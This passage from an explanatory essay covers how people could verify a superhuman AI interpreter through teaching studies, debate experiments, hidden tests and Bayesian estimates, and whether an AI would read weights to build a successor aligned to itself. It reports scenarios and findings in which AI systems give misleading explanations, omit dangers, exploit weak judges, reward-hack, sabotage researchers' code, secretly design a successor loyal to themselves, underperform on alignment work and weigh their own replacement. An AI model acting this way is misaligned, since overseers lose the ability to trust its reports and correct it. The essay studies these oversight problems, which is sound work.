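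| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 after. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, sometimes by giving up the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after. Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back material, even if it left the king less safe. A grandmaster who studied that one found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

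All four players saw AlphaZero's continuations, so there was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

A similar method could help people check an interpretation that uses an unfamiliar concept. The study counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measured how well people could predict a network. An interpreter could give people examples of a concept and have them predict how the network will respond to new inputs. If their predictions improve, they have evidence that the concept describes something in the network, even if they can't define it. But even after a lesson, some of the best chess players in the world got only 46% of the puzzles right, which is far from the reliability that a safety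 check needs.

We also learn little from the study about concepts that are hard to teach, because the team removed them. Many of the discarded directions may not have been concepts, so we can't conclude that people can't learn 98% of AlphaZero's concepts. And AlphaZero had no opportunity to mislead anyone, since the team took the concepts from its activations and search.

A language model could teach people its concepts by adapting its explanations to what each person already understands, as Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They accept that these conversations may leave things out, which makes them less suitable for high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive.

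### Who should make the predictions?

People can score an interpreter's predictions without following its reasoning, but good predictions don't always support the explanation that comes with them. For example, an interpreter could predict a customer-service model's next 1,000 replies perfectly by running a copy of it, then claim that the model always protects customers' data. Because the predictions came from the copy, they would be accurate whether or not the claim was true.

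To test the explanation, somebody else has to make the predictions from it alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* applies a similar standard to explanations that ignore a network's internals. Such explanations can be valuable if they let people predict behaviour they haven't seen. If a weaker AI makes the predictions, it may respond to hints in the explanation that mean nothing to people. Researchers have shown that language models can write misleading explanations that pass automated checks.

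Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice the network's mistakes. In one of his examples, a medical network attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, and the explanation is that this is common in the patient's age group. A doctor who knows that the patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different can reject the diagnosis without understanding the network. By this standard, even a convincing explanation fails if it makes the doctor trust a wrong diagnosis.

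This works as long as the expert knows something relevant that the network got wrong. A doctor would find it harder to judge a diagnosis based on a pattern that no doctor has noticed.

### Comparing several interpreters

People could also give the same network to several interpreters and compare the reports. If each interpreter misses a dangerous objective in 10% of the networks that have one, three interpreters with independent errors will all miss it in 0.1% of those networks, while three copies with identical blind spots will all miss it in 10%. Nearly all the agents that Chen and colleagues tested proposed the same approach to sycophancy, which suggests that copies can be very similar.

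Even interpreters from different developers might agree for the wrong reason. If both predict what the same graders expect to hear, they will often give the same report. Comparing their reports can expose careless mistakes, but not this shared habit. It would be more informative to give the interpreters different evidence, for example by letting only one of them see the training data, and ask people to investigate where the reports conflict.

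### Debates with a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. A judge who would not have found a flaw in an argument alone may still recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

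| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Several people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why people did so badly before the debates. Debate clearly helped them, but their 58% accuracy was only eight points better than a coin flip. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, members of a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of an incorrect minority.

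*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The table compares these judges with judges that heard only the solver. The score weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

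| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7 or +14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No clear effect |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | No clear effect |

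In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic took part. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

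A judge can be useful even on problems it usually can't solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Flash could still check a specific objection, such as that a proposed rule doesn't fit one of the examples. On programming problems, critics could name an input on which a program fails.

Neither experiment involved interpretations of networks, but some interpretations resemble these problems more than others. If an interpreter claims that a neuron detects citrus fruit, a critic can object by producing a sentence about lemons that leaves the neuron inactive. A debate over whether a network wants approval may be more like the one about mirror life, where the judge had only the arguments to rely on.

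Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four kinds of oversight, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four methods did worse as the system became stronger.

### Hidden tests and weak graders

Developers can plant objectives in some of the networks they give an interpreter to examine. If it can't tell which networks are tests, it can't mislead people about the others without risking a wrong answer on a test. By the earlier formula for random queries, an interpreter that misreports 10% of networks has about a 4% chance of passing 30 tests. Even 100 tests without a mistake wouldn't rule out an interpreter that misreports 3% of networks, since it would pass them all about 5% of the time.

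The calculation is useless if the interpreter recognises the tests, because it can then answer those correctly and mislead people in other cases. A network with one planted habit may be easy to distinguish from a commercial model. Developers can also only plant objectives they have thought of, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the interpreter would correctly report unfamiliar ones.

Another approach is to train a strong interpreter on the judgements of weaker graders, in the hope that it learns what they are trying to judge instead of copying their mistakes. There is evidence that strong models trained this way can outperform their graders. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Burns and colleagues in which supervision from weak models brought out abilities of stronger ones. But if the graders' mistakes are predictable, the theorem by Friedl and colleagues implies that a model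 that fits the grades perfectly will copy them. The approach therefore depends on the model departing from the grades where they are wrong.

Debate might improve the grades. Carro and colleagues cite two training experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on feedback from an AI. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developers intended.

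### Showing a danger and ruling one out

How hard it is to check a superhuman interpreter depends on what it claims. If it claims that a certain phrase makes a network leak passwords, people can test this with a single prompt containing the phrase. They don't need to trust the interpreter to do this, even if nobody could follow the analysis that found the phrase.

An interpreter can't show with a single demonstration that a network never leaks passwords. If it never looked for leaks, it can submit the same report as an interpreter that searched thoroughly and found none. People can ask for a demonstration of any danger an interpreter reports, so an interpreter that wanted to mislead them would do better to leave out a real danger than to invent one.

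A clean report is still some evidence, and planted objectives can help people estimate how much. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a network has a dangerous objective. Let $s$ be the chance that the interpreter finds and reports such an objective if it exists, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the probability of a dangerous objective is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s) + 0.9}$$

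| Chance of finding and reporting the objective | Remaining probability after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the success rates of Anthropic's auditing agents, working alone and with their findings combined. At those rates, a clean report barely changes the probability. A superhuman interpreter might achieve the success rate in the last row on planted objectives, but the calculation would apply to a real network only if its objective were as easy to find as the planted ones and the interpreter reported it as honestly.

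People can learn more from a clean report by asking a second interpreter to refute it and rewarding that interpreter only for dangers it can demonstrate. They would then judge demonstrations instead of arguments. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments helped in a similar way, mostly by giving judges specific grounds to reject wrong solutions. But if the second interpreter also finds no dangers, people have only another failed search, and the two interpreters may have the same blind spots.

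A demonstration should use an input the network might really receive, because an interpreter could make almost any network produce a harmful reply by changing its activations enough. One harmful reply also shows only that the network can behave this way, not what its objective is. Showing that its objective is approval takes experiments like the one with the user who dislikes being agreed with. People can run those experiments if they can recognise approval. If the objective is an outcome they have no concept of, they would first have to learn the concept from examples, as the grandmasters did.

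People can sometimes rule out a specific danger by trying every input or checking a proof. But nobody can define "nothing harmful" in a way that covers every case, so people have to ask about dangers such as leaked passwords, sabotage and flattery one at a time. If the interpreter finds a danger that nobody has thought to ask about, people depend on the interpreter to report it.

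## What would better weight reading mean for an AI that wants to verify its successor?

An AI that interprets a network for its own purposes doesn't have to convince anyone that its report is honest. An AI with its own goals would have a strong reason to interpret networks this way if it was about to build a more capable system, because a successor with different goals could become a competitor it can't beat. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, calls this the successor alignment problem, which an AI has to solve to build more capable successors that are aligned to itself.

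After the MIT experiments, the Hindustan Times reports, some observers speculated that a future AI could rewrite its own weights and set off runaway self-improvement. Others hoped AI systems would help people catch misbehaviour in future models. Better weight reading could serve both purposes.

### How a successor could end up with different goals

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives the example of an AI whose developers reward it for making paper clips. It earns the reward by bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable AI with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is more efficient, and comes to value casting. Although the developers would consider this an improvement, the first AI would see the successor as a rival for metal it could have bent.

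Copying its reward function doesn't help an AI pass its goals on to a successor, because the AI doesn't value the reward itself. The AI may be able to read the reward function's code, but the goals it learned aren't stored in any one place among its billions of weights. Salib, a law professor, concludes that the AI could pass on these goals reliably only if it could first interpret them fully, which is also one of the main hurdles for people.

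He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

An AI could try to avoid the problem by running many exact copies of itself. But if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy is a competitor. It could also run the same network on faster hardware, which Salib considers less risky. But that might require building a chip factory, which people could notice, and a much faster AI might still develop new priorities. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib considers whether an AI could stop its training just before its goals changed. He doubts that it could, unless it "had solved interpretability" and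 could monitor the relevant weights.

### Two stories about building a successor

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fictional AI called Sable runs into this problem. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, further training would change Sable's goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. It therefore settles for more limited systems, replacing a smaller model's weights with ones it prefers shortly before its developer is due to release the model. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable also builds versions of itself that are smarter in one field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders".

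In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They don't expect this obstacle to last, because later AIs might learn to read and edit their weights, or design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, gives the fullest account of how an AI might do this. An AI called Agent-4 does most of the research at a fictional company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain wants the next model, Agent-5, to follow the company's written rules, but Agent-4 secretly designs it to serve Agent-4. At first, Agent-4 knows as little as people do about how an AI's goals work. But it runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking 60 times as fast as a person, which adds up to 18 million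 years of thinking per year.

Agent-4 first runs huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks to explain effects such as superposition. It uses the results to write simpler and more efficient algorithms, some of them unfamiliar to people, for the same tasks. It then works out which of its methods still work on larger networks, improves them, and applies them to itself. The result is Agent-5, with many of its weights rewritten as very long but readable code. Because Agent-4 has learned how its own network works, it can build its successor from parts it understands instead of training one and then inspecting it.

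In the story, this also makes Agent-5 more capable. Training improves a network through small changes, so the network can get stuck with a design that no small change improves much. An AI that understood the design could make a large change instead. For example, language models are much worse at arithmetic than calculators, so such an AI could build an exact calculator into the network.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't show that these steps would work, and they stress that this part of the scenario is guesswork. In experiments so far, making networks readable has usually involved a trade-off, both in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse networks and in Steerling-8B, the model with named concepts. But people designed those networks, and a much better interpreter might find designs that avoid that trade-off.

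### Would an AI wait until it could check?

Salib argues that an AI that couldn't align a successor would have good reason not to build one. Its behavior depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving AI, and aligning an improved AI with its own goals.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| See the danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
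| See the danger, align, improve | Starts once it can improve AI |
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improves itself at first, then waits until it can align a successor |
| Any order with aligning before seeing the danger | Improves itself without a pause |

He considers the first order by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, but few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs are about as capable as people, at least if the AIs have any say in it.

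In two of the orders in the last row, the AI learns to align successors before it can improve AI at all. Salib thinks these are less worrying than they look, because if aligning AI were the easier problem, people, who can already improve AI, would soon solve it too. But this assumes that the same problems are hard for people and AIs. If aligning a successor depends mainly on reading weights, an AI that reads them far better than people might solve alignment long before people do. Salib accepts something similar for superhuman AIs that people build directly, which he expects would solve alignment first.

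If he is right that AIs would hold back from building successors, better weight reading would give them less reason to. A method that lets people check AI systems could also let an AI go ahead with a successor it had been afraid to build.

Waiting may be bad for the AI too. Salib points out that people will probably stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an AI cares only about whether the next system shares its goals, and expects a 10% chance of that if people build it. It would do better to build the successor itself, even with a 50% chance of getting the goals wrong. Salib also describes how AIs could obstruct people's research, for example by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data.

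Several AIs might also have to agree to hold back, since an AI that didn't care about preserving its goals would have no reason to wait. Salib suggests they could reveal their plans by showing each other their code, but only if each could understand the others' code, which may be a hard interpretability problem. Better weight reading could therefore help AIs agree on a pause as well as end one.

### How the AI's position compares with people's

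Even if an AI reads networks better than people can, its successor may be harder to read than any network people now study. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-3, a very capable AI, has to oversee its successor, Agent-4. It can't work out how Agent-4's circuits function or follow the internal language Agent-4 reasons in. Simple detectors flag thoughts about deception, but they also raise false alarms.

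An AI doesn't start with any special knowledge of its own design. *AI 2027* compares this to people being born without knowing neuroscience. If the successor is a retrained copy, the AI can look for changes by comparing the two sets of weights, but so can its developers, who have both files. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-5's architecture is substantially different from its predecessor's, so a weight-by-weight comparison wouldn't work.

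An AI could make each check easier by building a successor only slightly more capable than itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the first AIs to match people could start this way, and would initially face much the same problem as people do. The essay is about AIs that people can still trust, but an AI pursuing its own goals could also take small steps. It would then need more checks, and the risk would grow with each step. By the earlier formula for random queries, a 1% chance per step of changing the goals without the AI noticing adds up to about 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. To keep the total for ten steps at 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.1%. Changes too small to notice could also add up, unless the AI compared each successor with the original as well as with the previous version.

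If the successor is also larger than the AI reading it, that AI faces the same difficulty with scale as people do and will have to rely on programs that summarise the weights. Agent-4 partly avoids this by making Agent-5 readable from the start.

Agent-4 has far more working time than people, because its copies do about a year's thinking each week, while OpenBrain's managers worry about a Chinese competitor two months behind. But experiments also need computing power, so earlier in the scenario, 300,000 copies thinking 50 times as fast as people speed up the company's progress on algorithms only about fiftyfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this to limit interpretability less, because it needs more thought and less computing power than other research. This is plausible for tiny networks, but less so for behaviour that appears only in long runs of a large model.

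It's less clear whether people or the AI need the higher standard of assurance. A mistake could be irreversible for both, since a hostile successor could also destroy the AI that built it. An AI facing replacement might accept a large risk, as in the example of the 50% chance. People might choose not to build the successor, though OpenBrain's management feels unable to wait. Neither can rule out every exception by reading the weights, because the limits on finding rare triggers apply to any interpreter. But the AI can act on its own reading, whereas people who rely on an AI interpreter also have to consider whether it is telling the truth.

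### What would the AI compare its successor with?

To check that a successor shares its goals, an AI needs to know what its own goals are. Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and can't easily tell which are its real goals and which are only habits or means to an end. It postpones most of these questions and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can keep growing in whatever way it turns out to want.

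This gives Agent-4 something simpler to check, but Agent-4 still has to decide what counts as safe. A similar problem arises with the heating network that minimises the temperature gap when somebody is home and the electricity bill when nobody is. An interpreter could find both objectives and the switch between them. But if a successor always puts comfort first, the interpreter can't tell from the weights whether the successor has lost one of the original goals or corrected a flaw.

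Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to resolve such conflicts according to whatever drives govern it while it reflects. A curious AI, for example, might choose to replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. A simple comparison of its goals with its successor's would then show a difference that the AI wanted. To verify its successor, the AI would need to know which changes it approves of as well as its present goals. The argument for checking doesn't apply to an AI with no learned objective, because it has nothing to preserve.

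### Could people use the same interpreter?

People could ask an AI interpreter to read the successor for them or to teach them its methods. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 protects its advantage by hiding what it has learned, because people might otherwise use its discoveries to align Agent-4 itself. It claims that its research is too complicated for people and gives needlessly confusing explanations. It also deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that could solve the problem or expose Agent-4.

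How much of the advantage remains depends on how well people can check the interpreter. Suppose an AI can detect a fraction $s$ of successors whose goals differ from the intended ones. People think there is a chance $h$ that it reports honestly, and if it doesn't, they can still catch a fraction $c$ of the bad successors with their own tests. Compared with an AI that does its own reading with the same skill, people's detection rate is lower by

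$$(1-h)(s-c)$$

The difference disappears if the interpreter is certain to be honest, or if people's tests catch as much as it does. With $s$ = 99% and $c$ = 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the interpreter is honest | People's detection rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 0 points |
| 90% | 90.1% | 8.9 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 44.5 points |

A weaker interpreter that people can trust may therefore be more useful than a stronger one they can't. If an older model detects only 70% of bad successors but always reports the ones it detects, people do better with it than with the interpreter in the last row. OpenBrain's safety team similarly proposes suspending Agent-4 and having Agent-3 design a transparent system, even if that system is less capable. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.
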